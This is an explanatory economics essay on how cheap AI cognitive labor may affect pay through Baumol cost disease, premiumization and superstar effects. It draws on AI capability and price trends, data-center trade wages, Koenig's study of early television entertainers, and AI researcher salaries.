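# Baumol Effects and Superstar Pay in an Economy with Cheap Cognitive Labor

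## Three ways cheap cognitive work can change pay

Cognitive labor is paid work that involves handling information, such as writing, coding, analyzing, advising, and answering questions. Until recently only people could do most of it, so its price was largely the price of their time. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now do a growing part of it for far less, and economists expect this to change pay in three ways, all of which they had described long before such programs existed.

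The Baumol effect, or cost disease, raises pay in jobs where productivity is not growing, because employers must compete for workers with industries where productivity and pay are growing. The economist William Baumol illustrated it with a string quartet, which needs the same number of players and the same amount of time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago.

Premiumization is a shift in spending and pay toward the scarce human-made or high-end version of something that has become cheap. If anyone can buy a passable portrait for pennies, some customers will spend more than before on a painter.

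The superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen modeled in 1981, turns a small lead in talent into a very large lead in income, because the best can serve a much larger market. Recordings let one singer reach millions of listeners, and few of them will choose the tenth-best singer to save a dollar.

These outcomes can occur together, but they benefit different people. The Baumol effect could raise the pay of millions of nurses and teachers, while the superstar effect might enrich a few dozen members of a profession and lower the pay of the rest.

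### What has become cheap

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, at about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

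The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that holds for the newest tasks too, the 27-hour estimate could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

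Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Developers train them largely by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can mark each attempt right or wrong. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, including the two at the top of its capability ranking, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues do see models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

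The price of AI is harder to determine than its ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch's Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five standard tests and found that it fell by a factor of 13 each year. One of the tests is a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. Scoring 75% on it cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in early 2025, and 0.04 cents with a newer OpenAI model less than 18 months later.

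Other measures show a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI text and code services that adjusts for the capability of the models on sale. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall at all in the last seven of those months. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye describe a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is just good enough, whereas Zhu averages over the whole market, including expensive new models. Zhu's data do not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. One reason that price could hold up, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, is that AI agents, which work through a job in many steps, use far more tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill) than a program that answers one question. The price of a finished piece of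 work has therefore probably fallen less than the price of a single answer of given quality, which has fallen dramatically.

### Tasks, displacement and demand

A job is a bundle of tasks. An accountant's week includes data entry, arithmetic, checking, advising and reassuring clients, and the effect of software on the accountant depends on which of these tasks it takes over. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, contrasts accounting with ride-hailing. Accounting software took over supporting tasks and left the expertise to people. In ride-hailing, software replaced the expertise. Somebody still had to drive, but knowing a city's streets was no longer worth much once a phone could give directions. Counting the tasks that AI can do in each job would not show this difference.

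When a machine takes over a task at lower cost, each unit of output needs fewer paid hours, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Lower costs bring lower prices, customers buy more, and producers need more of every task the machine cannot do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) traces this distinction to work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor, in which wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

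Economists measure these effects with elasticities, which are ratios of percentage changes. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If it is above one, customers spend more in total after a price cut; if it is below one, they spend less. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one percent. It matters because a price cut leaves customers slightly richer, and they spend the savings on whatever people buy more of as they get richer.

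The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. When it is below one, producers need both inputs, so if trucks get cheaper, a larger share of the cost of haulage goes to drivers. When it is above one, producers switch to the cheaper input so much that the expensive input's share shrinks. In Wabenga Yango's model of a whole economy, better AI raises wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI stays below a certain threshold, and lowers them beyond it. Standard estimates are well below that threshold, but they come from past data and may be a poor guide to machines that can take over most of a job.

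A task that output cannot do without, and that limits the total while the other tasks speed up, is a bottleneck or weak link; growth models built on weak links give human work a lasting value for this reason. Autor's test for a bottleneck is whether anyone would miss the workers if they stayed at home. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the wage of a group of workers is

wage = α × Y / L,

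where Y is the economy's output, L is the number of workers in the group, and α is the weight of the tasks that only they can do. α is also the group's share of total income. Added up over all workers, it gives the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital.

The formula shows why a wage and the labor share can move in opposite directions. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 60%, so the average worker earns $60,000 and owners of capital receive $40,000 per worker. AI then raises output per worker to $150,000 and takes over enough tasks to cut the labor share to 50%. The average worker now earns $75,000, or 25% more. Owners also receive $75,000 per worker, nearly double what they had. Whether AI has been good for workers can therefore depend on whether one looks at their pay alone or compares their gain with the owners'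 gain.

### A $100 report

Suppose a consulting report sells for $100, of which $60 pays for drafting and $40 pays for judgment, which means deciding what to recommend and taking responsibility for it. Clients buy 1,000 reports a month, produced by fifteen drafters and ten judges who each earn $4,000 a month. Each judge handles 100 reports a month. Now suppose AI makes drafting free.

The drafters lose their work. Whether the judges gain depends on how many other people can do what they do. If nobody else can, and the ten judges are already fully booked, supply stays at 1,000 reports. Clients would want more than that at $40, so they bid the price back up to $100, where they want exactly 1,000. Each judge collects the whole $100 per report and earns $10,000 a month, and the clients gain nothing from free drafting.

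Now suppose all fifteen drafters can judge as well as the original ten. Together the twenty-five can handle 2,500 reports, so the price must fall until clients buy that many. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the price falls to $40 and everyone earns $4,000, as before. The table shows each judge's monthly income in other cases, including one where fifteen newcomers also join.

| People able to judge | Price elasticity 0.5 | Price elasticity 1 | Price elasticity 2 |
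|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 25 | $1,600 | $4,000 | about $6,300 |
| 40 | about $600 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

Judges earn more than before only if there are fewer of them than it would take to write all the reports clients would buy at $40. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients would buy about 1,600 reports a month, enough to keep sixteen judges at their old income. If it is 2, they would buy 6,250, enough for more than sixty. Any judges beyond that number push income below its old level.

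The middle row also applies to an occupation in which twenty-five people each wrote and judged 40 reports a month. Free drafting lets each of them finish 100. They earn more only if the lower price leads clients to spend more on reports in total, which requires a price elasticity of demand above one.

Real markets would produce less extreme results. People would leave for other work long before their income fell to $600, which would raise the pay of those who stayed. An employer, or the company selling the AI, might also keep part of the fee.

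This one market can produce all three outcomes. If judges earn $10,000, other employers have to raise pay to keep workers who could become judges, even where the work itself has not changed (the Baumol effect). A client who pays $40 instead of $100 has $60 left and may put it toward a report that a well-known expert wrote by hand (premiumization). And if AI also lets the most trusted judge handle 1,000 reports a month instead of 100, that judge could serve every client alone and take up to $100,000. The other nine would then compete for clients willing to accept a less trusted judge at a lower price.

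The report's price and the number of judges are invented, but the same four questions apply to any occupation that AI affects: what became cheap, what stayed scarce, how many people can supply the scarce part, and whether one supplier can now serve many more buyers.

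## The string quartet: why pay rises where productivity does not

Baumol got his idea from studying theaters and orchestras with the economist William Bowen in the 1960s. Their work for the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, led to the 1966 book *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*. Performances kept getting more expensive, although performers were no less efficient than before. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) applied the same explanation to schools, hospitals, restaurants and city governments.

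Baumol sorted work by whether buyers care how much labor goes into it. Someone buying an air conditioner does not, so manufacturers can cut labor hours year after year. Parents do care how many pupils share a teacher, and few would think a school twice as productive because it had doubled its class sizes. Baumol's extreme case, in his 1967 paper, was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor. He expected critics and audiences to dislike any attempt to reduce those hours. He called manufacturing "progressive" and work such as teaching and music "nonprogressive", though he granted that the difference is one of degree.

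### The two-sector model

Baumol's model economy has only two sectors. Let the nonprogressive one give concerts and the progressive one make goods:

concerts = a × L₁

goods = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

L₁ and L₂ are the hours people work in each sector, and a and b are output per hour at the start. Factory productivity grows at a constant rate r, so after t years it is e^(rt) times its starting level. At 2% a year it doubles in about 35 years. Concert productivity never changes.

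Workers can change jobs, so both sectors must pay the same wage. Baumol assumed that this wage keeps pace with factory productivity:

wage = W × e^(rt)

where W is the wage at the start. He also ignored every cost except labor, which makes the cost of one unit equal to the hourly wage divided by output per hour:

cost of a concert = (W / a) × e^(rt)

cost of a good = W / b

The cost of a good stays constant because productivity rises as fast as the wage. Productivity in concerts does not rise, so their cost grows without limit as wages rise. A concert costs (b/a) × e^(rt) times as much as a good. This ratio does not depend on how fast wages grow, because both sectors pay the same wage.

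A sector can become more productive and still become more expensive. *You Don’t Understand the ‘Chart of the Century’* (Vincent, 2026) extends the model to many sectors. In this version, a sector's unit cost rises whenever its productivity grows more slowly than general wages. If wages rise by 2% a year and a clinic treats 1% more patients per hour each year, its cost per patient still rises by about 1% a year.

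### Goods and concerts in numbers

Suppose an hour of work makes either one good or one concert, and the wage is $20, so each costs $20. Factory productivity then rises fourfold. If the good still sells for $20, an hour in the factory now brings in $80, and factories competing for workers bid the wage up to $80. Concert promoters have to pay $80 too, or their musicians will leave for the factory, so a concert now costs $80.

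The musicians play as they did before but can buy four times as many goods. Concertgoers who work for a living lose nothing, because an hour's pay still buys one concert.

Where people work depends on what they want to buy. Suppose they always want one concert with each good. At first, 50 of every 100 workers make goods and 50 give concerts, producing 50 of each an hour. After output per goods worker rises fourfold, 20 workers can make 80 goods while the other 80 give 80 concerts.

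| Goods per factory hour | Wage and concert price | Share of workers in the factory | Pairs per hour from 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | $80 | 20% | 80 |
| 16 | $320 | about 6% | about 94 |
| no limit | no limit | close to 0% | close to 100 |

The first fourfold rise in factory productivity raises total output by 60%. Another fourfold rise adds 18%, and all later progress adds about 6%, because 100 workers can't give more than 100 concerts an hour. Baumol showed that, in general, if people keep buying the two products in fixed proportions, workers move into the sector that does not improve and growth slows toward zero. Weak-link growth models apply the same limit to individual tasks in production.

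If consumers instead always spend half their money on each product, 50 workers stay in each sector and produce 200 goods and 50 concerts. Concerts become a small part of what the economy makes, but no musician loses work. If consumers cut back more than that when the price rises, musicians lose work. Baumol expected this to happen to many crafts. He thought fine restaurants, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes would become luxuries, and amateurs would take over much of the rest. Colleges, by contrast, could keep raising their fees because families would keep paying them. The Baumol effect raises pay in a stagnant occupation, but employment there may still fall.

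### Prices since 1948

If Baumol was right, prices should have risen most in the industries where productivity grew least. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested this on industry data for 1948 to 2001. In industries with stagnant productivity, relative prices clearly rose and relative output fell. Buyers had therefore turned away somewhat from what had become expensive, but not enough to stop these industries from growing as a share of the economy. Nordhaus found that this shift lowered overall productivity growth.

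Later studies found similar results. Vincent cites a test by the economist Jochen Hartwig that covered 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2002 and supported Baumol's mechanism as a cause of rising health spending under very different health systems. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, reports that the prices of health care, education and personal services have grown 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods since 1950.

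Some prices have risen much more than that. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research institute, found that the inflation-adjusted price of American higher education was nearly six times as high in 2016 as in 1950. A gap of 1.3 points a year would have little more than doubled it over that period. Either productivity in education has been unusually stagnant or tuition has also risen for other reasons, and Vincent accepts that subsidies, licensing rules and market power can push costs up further.

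Workers have also moved toward sectors where productivity grows slowly. Since the end of 2023, jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025). Haver economist Andy Cates attributes this mainly to aging populations and patient backlogs, so it is weak evidence of any effect of AI.

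Economists agree more about the price pattern than about its cause. In a poll on cost disease in Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease*, Pete Klenow of Stanford strongly agreed, because prices and productivity move in opposite directions across industries. David Cutler of Harvard was uncertain because health care has a lot of technological change. Nordhaus disagreed, although his own data had shown the price pattern, and wrote that the outcome "could go either way depending upon labor demand".

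### When the factory hires nobody

AI could break Baumol's model by eliminating the demand for factory labor. In the model, musicians' pay rises because they could take factory jobs instead. This works even if the factory employs few people. At sixteen goods an hour, it employs only about 6 workers in 100, but the wage is still $320 because one more worker would add sixteen goods an hour. If machines make the goods without any help, one more worker adds nothing, and musicians have no better-paid factory job to leave for. Their pay then depends on how much people spend on concerts and other human services.

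Let G be the value of the goods the machines make, all of which goes to the machines' owners. Households, owners included, spend a share h of total income on human services, which cost nothing but labor. Total income is G plus wages, so

wages = h × (G + wages)

and solving for wages gives

wages = h / (1 − h) × G

Wages divided by total income equal h, so the labor share in this economy is the share of income that people spend on human work.

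Suppose that for every 100 workers the machines make $4,000 worth of goods an hour, and h is 20%. Total wages are then $1,000 an hour, or $10 per worker. If the machines become four times as productive at unchanged prices, G rises to $16,000. If h stays at 20%, each worker earns $40, and pay rises as fast as in Baumol's model. But if people want mostly machine-made things as they get richer, and h falls to 5%, each worker earns about $8.40, less than before. Pay falls if h drops below about 6%.

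Machine productivity therefore raises pay across the economy only if the fast sector would still hire another worker at the higher wage, or if enough of the new income goes to human work. The value of h depends on how people's tastes change as they grow richer and on who receives the income. If the owners of machines spend most of their income on more machines built by other machines, h is low even when those owners enjoy concerts.

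Wong argues that AI can never take over some human work, because it learns from records and no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil has stopped following. As AI gets cheaper, spending shifts toward tasks that need this kind of experience, and its price rises because people can supply only a limited amount of it. Wong calls this a Baumol channel and expects the gap between service and goods prices to widen.

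The argument assumes that AI will continue to lack this experience and that nothing can replace it. But companies can record lessons and consultations along with their outcomes, and an AI trained on enough of them might respond to a confused pupil as well as a teacher does, without having felt what the teacher feels. Wong's point about measurement holds either way. Common measures of exposure to AI rank both registered nurses and paralegals as highly exposed, even though nursing depends far more on dealing with people.

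### Electricians and data centers

The building trades allow a test with current data. AI companies are spending heavily on data centers, which still need people to install their wiring, plumbing and cooling. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, argued that this work would raise the price of home repairs, because a technician who can earn $150 an hour installing data center cooling will not fix a home air conditioner for less. Danco, who writes for the venture capital firm a16z, offered this as an illustration, without wage data.

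Data from 2025 and 2026 support the first half of the argument, that data centers raise pay for those who build them. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis of federal pay records by the accounting firm KPMG. In the dozen states building the most data centers, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% a year for all industries nationwide. *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Liezel Once, 2026) describes a similar comparison by the consultancy Oxford Economics. Since late 2021, wages in commercial building, which includes data centers, have risen 8.8% relative to industrial building in the ten busiest states and 3.6% elsewhere. Oxford's economists called the difference suggestive but not statistically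 conclusive.

*Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots*, a study by the payroll company Gusto, uses records from more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Tradespeople in the counties with the most data center capacity earned 7.1% more than those elsewhere, or 5.8% more after adjusting for living costs, occupation and company size. Plumbers earned 20% more. Electricians earned 2.5% less, which Gusto says is because its customers rarely include the large union contractors that wire data centers. Its economists do not claim that data centers caused the overall pay difference, and these counties may have paid better before the boom. However, according to the literature review in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), a county's first large data center raises total private employment by 3.5 to 5%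 over five to six years and also increases wages.

The effect is hard to see nationally. Construction wages rose about 3.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). The bureau recorded a 3.4% rise in pay and benefits for all civilian workers during 2025. The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, only 1.3% more than a year earlier, according to bureau figures that the software vendor Classet quotes. That median can understate raises, because an influx of new, low-paid hires pulls it down.

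Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, reports a stronger rise of 5% in hourly construction pay in the year to May 2026 (*Construction Employment Increases by 17,000 In May*, 2026). Average hourly pay also goes up when workers move from building houses to better-paid data center jobs or work more overtime, whereas the bureau's index keeps the mix of jobs fixed. Many tradespeople may therefore be earning more by changing jobs, while rates for the same job rise much more slowly.

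The raises for data center electricians look more like the result of extra demand than of cost disease. In Baumol's model, workers in the fast sector earn more because each hour produces more. The electricians earn more because technology companies want many of them at once and an apprenticeship takes four to five years, as the business news site Quartz notes, not because they wire faster. They are in the same position as the ten fully booked judges of the $100 report. Simonson told Osmonbekov that developers treat labor costs as minor next to the income they expect from opening sooner.

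Cost disease would appear in the second half of Danco's argument, where pay for work on homes catches up, but that has not happened yet. KPMG found that pay at residential electrical contractors rose 2.6% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 6.7% at non-residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000. Workers have moved to non-residential work instead. Residential contractors lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while contractors working on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600. Oxford Economics estimates that up to 45,000 more people would be building homes in the ten busiest states if those states had followed the rest of the country.

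Weak demand for new homes, which Simonson blames mostly on mortgage rates and house prices, also holds residential pay down. A housing recovery would force homebuilders to compete harder for the same crews, and the crews' pay might then catch up. Homeowners may already be waiting longer for work, since Quartz warns them to expect delays as well as higher bills. But residential electrical work was backed up before the boom.

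The two explanations would be easier to tell apart once the construction boom ended. A raise caused by a shortage of crews would fade as the projects finished and the apprentices qualified, while one caused by cost disease would last, because it would depend on how productive the rest of the economy had become and whether it was still hiring.

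## Television entertainers and AI researchers: how wider reach concentrates pay

An electrician can wire only one building at a time, so even the best one in a city does a tiny part of its wiring. Recordings free a singer from this limit, and Rosen's superstar effect depends on that difference. Economists usually name two conditions for the effect. Customers must care about quality, so that hearing two mediocre singers does not make up for missing a good one, and some technology must let one person serve many customers at little extra cost.

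Pay is more unequal in occupations with wide reach. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compares five occupations using American wage data. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

### Ten singers and one recording

Suppose ten towns each have one singer, who performs for 1,000 listeners at $10 each and earns $10,000. Then someone invents recordings that cost almost nothing to copy, and all 10,000 listeners buy the best singer's recording for $2. That singer now earns $20,000, and the other nine earn nothing. Listeners spend $20,000 in total instead of $100,000.

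The listeners' $80,000 and the star's extra $10,000 equal the $90,000 that the other nine singers lost, so the gains and losses in money cancel out. The real gain is that nine towns hear a better singer and nine people are free to do other work, though they may earn less at it.

The $2 price depends on the second-best singer, who can make recordings too and would rather sell them for pennies than not at all. The star can therefore charge only about what listeners will pay for the difference in quality:

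star's income = value of the lead to each listener × number of listeners

If listeners valued the star only 50 cents more than the runner-up, the star would earn $5,000, half as much as before recordings. In a country of 10 million listeners, the same 50-cent difference would bring in $5 million. The same reasoning applies to companies that can serve a whole market. It explains the effect of wider reach, which is a different change from cheap tools that let many more people make songs or books.

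Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model works without imperfect substitution, meaning customers' dislike of mediocre substitutes, because the most talented people earn disproportionately more by selling more. Perri needs imperfect substitution to explain why pay for the same amount of work also rises faster and faster with talent.

### Matching talent to audiences

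Most markets have several stars who reach audiences of different sizes. Economists describe these markets with assignment models, which match workers to employers. They have applied the models to chief executives, whose decisions affect more money at a larger company, and to lawyers and financiers. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Felix Koenig (2021) used one to derive predictions about entertainers, then tested those predictions on the arrival of television.

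In the model, each theater hires one performer, and its revenue is

revenue = π × (s × t)^(1/φ)

where s is the size of the theater, t is the performer's talent, π is the price of entertainment, and φ is a measure of how costly it is to put on large shows. Size and talent multiply each other, so a slightly better performer adds more revenue in a big theater than in a small one. The biggest theater therefore outbids the others for the best performer, the second biggest gets the second best, and so on down. Each performer earns more than the one just below by the extra revenue that the difference in talent brings in.

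Koenig assumes that talent and theater size both follow Pareto distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Pay then depends only on a performer's rank:

wage = λ × p^(−k), with k = (α + β) / φ

p is the share of performers who are at least as good as a given performer, so it is 0.01 for someone who just makes the top 1%. α and β measure how unequal theater sizes and talents are, and λ rises and falls with the price of entertainment.

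A technology such as television lowers φ by making large shows cheaper to put on. This raises k, which widens the gap between each rank and the next. The stars also supply so much more entertainment that its price falls, and λ falls with it. Suppose k rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and λ falls from $10,000 to $5,000.

| Performer's rank | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $14,000 | $8,400 |
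| Top 10% | $32,000 | $28,000 |
| Top 1% | $100,000 | $158,000 |
| Top 0.01% | $1 million | $5 million |

Nobody has become more or less talented, but only the top 6% of performers earn more than before.

Koenig drew four predictions from the model. More performers should reach extremely high incomes, and the growth should be fastest at the very top. Jobs with middling pay should become rarer. Some performers should leave entertainment because they can now earn more elsewhere. The losses would be smaller if people watched far more entertainment once it became cheaper. Standard models in which technology favors educated workers would not easily produce either the extreme gains at the top or the outright losses below it.

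### What television did to entertainers

Before television, American entertainers worked mostly in variety theaters, on the dramatic stage and at county fairs. Early television stations had to film most programs live near their own antennas, because recordings looked poor and few lines could carry programs between cities. Each new station therefore gave local performers a much bigger audience. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ranked places for station licenses by fixed characteristics such as population, so a boom in local entertainment could not bring a station sooner.

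Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labor markets. He compared the change in markets that gained a television station with the change over the same years in markets that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between markets and trends that affect all of them.

A television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who were among the top 1% of American earners, from about 4% to 8%. The number with pay between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half as much in percentage terms, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Entertainment jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became rarer, and the number of very low-paid ones grew.

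Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 22%. Koenig measured this loss wherever people could receive a television signal, including many places where no shows were filmed. Spending at county fairs suggests that television drew audiences away from live shows. In an earlier draft, Koenig found that fairs lost money on grandstand shows when television arrived, while sales of candy and rides held up.

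The draft also reports that a television station nearly tripled the audience of the biggest local shows and doubled their revenue. Pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers rose by about 20%, which was enough to lift many performers into the national top 1%. Gains were larger above that level, and the share of entertainment income going to the top 0.1% nearly doubled. Star performers received about 22 cents of each extra dollar their shows earned, whereas the singer with the $2 recording kept everything.

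Stars gained more where stations competed to hire them. In places with a single station, top pay hardly rose. Where there were two or more, the share of entertainers with top-1% incomes rose by about nine percentage points more than in single-station places, though with a wide margin of error. Top pay also hardly rose where regulators had blocked a second station. Wider reach created the extra revenue, and competition led stations to pass some of it on to performers.

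### Was it really television?

Koenig used a freeze in television licensing to check whether cities that received stations early were growing richer for other reasons. In 1948 the FCC discovered an error in the model it used to keep neighboring stations from interfering with each other. It stopped granting licenses for a review that officials expected to take about a year, but did not start again until 1952, so many cities next in line for a station had to wait. If something else had been enriching entertainers in the kind of city that the FCC favored, top pay should have risen in the waiting cities too. Koenig found no change in top pay there before, during or after the freeze.

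Koenig found no effect on doctors, engineers and managers in the cities that got television stations. He also traced 59 leading television performers of 1949 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners.

The effect also disappeared when filming moved away from local stations. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show good recordings made elsewhere, and filming moved to Los Angeles and New York. By 1969 entertainers in other cities with stations had lost their advantage, while top pay grew quickly in the two filming centers. Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, had a popular local show in Los Angeles but didn't become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

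These checks are strong evidence that television caused the change in the 1940s and 1950s, but a further calculation in Koenig's draft is much less convincing. Top entertainers' pay has grown from around $70,000 in 1939 to $3.5 million, in 2010 prices, and Koenig estimated that wider reach explains about two-thirds of that growth. Audiences for the biggest shows had grown about 200-fold, and Koenig multiplied 200 by the estimated effect of 0.17 to get a 34-fold increase in pay. But percentage effects compound, so a 17% raise for each of the seven or eight doublings in a 200-fold increase would only a little more than triple pay. Most of the later growth must have other causes, unless reach matters much more in a global market than it did in a single city.

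### Pay at AI labs

The companies that build the most capable AI models now pay their researchers similarly to how the entertainment industry pays performers. Epoch AI estimates that an AI postdoc earns about $50,000 a year and a superstar researcher more than $30 million, about 600 times as much. Most of the star's colleagues at the lab earn around a million dollars.

The figure for stars comes from news reports, and companies dispute the most famous of them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million to staff a new laboratory. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and a co-founder of Anthropic both confirmed the offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the sum combined several kinds of pay. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), a Chinese trade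 press article, mentions packages of up to $300 million over four years but warns that such numbers are inflated.

Wage records are more reliable but older. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to pay data held by the U.S. Census Bureau. Between 2001 and 2021, before the bidding of 2025, inflation-adjusted pay for the top 1% in industry more than tripled, from $595,000 to $1.94 million. For the top 1% in universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

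Epoch AI argues that both conditions for a superstar effect hold at the leading labs. ChatGPT's almost one billion users share the same handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. And a lab can't easily replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because its computing power limits how many experiments it can run.

An AI lab's computing budget plays the same role as a theater's size in Koenig's model. If a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less computing, a lab that spends $100 million a year on computing saves $1 million, and one that spends $10 billion saves $100 million. The larger lab can outbid the smaller one for that researcher, just as the biggest theater hires the best actor. Akcigit and colleagues found researchers moving in the direction this implies. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in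 2001, and the growing number leaving universities went mainly to large, long-established companies.

Unlike an extra television viewer, who takes nothing from the rest of the audience, every experiment uses computing power that another researcher could have used. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps if they all learn from the same two.

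The conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption. Five researchers with different ideas might together learn from four or five of the experiments, and then their number would make up for their lower quality. Even if it does not, stars compete with each other. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each additional researcher of the same quality adds much less than the one before. In that case, a lab that already employs many stars would have little reason to pay an extremely high salary for another.

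Epoch AI also knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality, which prevents a test like Koenig's. He could see which entertainers were already well paid before television arrived, and where it arrived by accident. No regulator has allocated computing power among AI labs at random.

### Pay below the top

The superstar model fits the gap between the best-paid AI researchers and the rest, but it doesn't predict the large raises that researchers below the top have been getting. Television lowered the pay of middling entertainers and put some of them out of work. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says that an ordinary researcher now considers 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000) the minimum acceptable salary, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns at the largest companies can earn 5,000 yuan or more a day, compared with an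 average of 10,000 a month two years earlier. These figures come from recruiters and employees, who may remember the best offers most clearly, but they show raises at every level.

A shortage explains the high pay of junior AI researchers better than reach does. Investment in AI has grown faster than the number of people who can do the work, so even junior researchers are in short supply, like the electricians who wire data centers. Reach may still explain why the highest-paid researchers earn so much more than those in the middle.

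Universities have not matched these raises, although the Baumol effect should push up pay at universities competing with Google for the same people. Akcigit and colleagues found that average academic pay, adjusted for inflation, has fallen since 2001 for AI researchers as well as others. Researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. As in homebuilding, employers that could not match pay elsewhere lost workers before they raised wages.

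### Bidding wars, secrets and signals

宁明亮Seerning explains the highest offers as insurance. A company estimates how much it would lose if a rival hired a researcher, and bids up to that amount. The extra pay goes to whichever job is the current bottleneck, so an equally able researcher's pay can fall when the bottleneck moves. The article cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so much of the money may have gone into moving the same people between companies.

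Bidding is also part of the superstar effect, as the cities with only one television station showed, but the two explanations differ over where the money comes from. Television stars drew on revenue their shows had already earned, while AI labs are bidding partly with money from investors and parent companies, in the hope of future revenue. Epoch AI suggests that if labs expect the winner of the race to take an enormous prize, a tiny improvement in the odds can justify an enormous salary. The bidding could then exceed the research's value to society, much as high-speed traders spend fortunes to trade slightly sooner than their rivals. If the superstar effect explains most of the gap, the gap should survive a fall in AI investment as long as people keep using the models, whereas the race explanation implies that top pay should fall as soon as investment does.

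Another possibility is that labs are paying for researchers' secrets, such as which experiments failed, how to mix the training data and which settings work. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a recipe, according to 华尔街见闻, and a rival could spend tens of millions of yuan on computing to rediscover one part of it. A recruiter told the site that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model from the start. Unlike talent, a recipe loses its value once several companies have it, so each time a researcher takes it to a new employer, the next move should pay less, unless the researcher has learned something new in the meantime.

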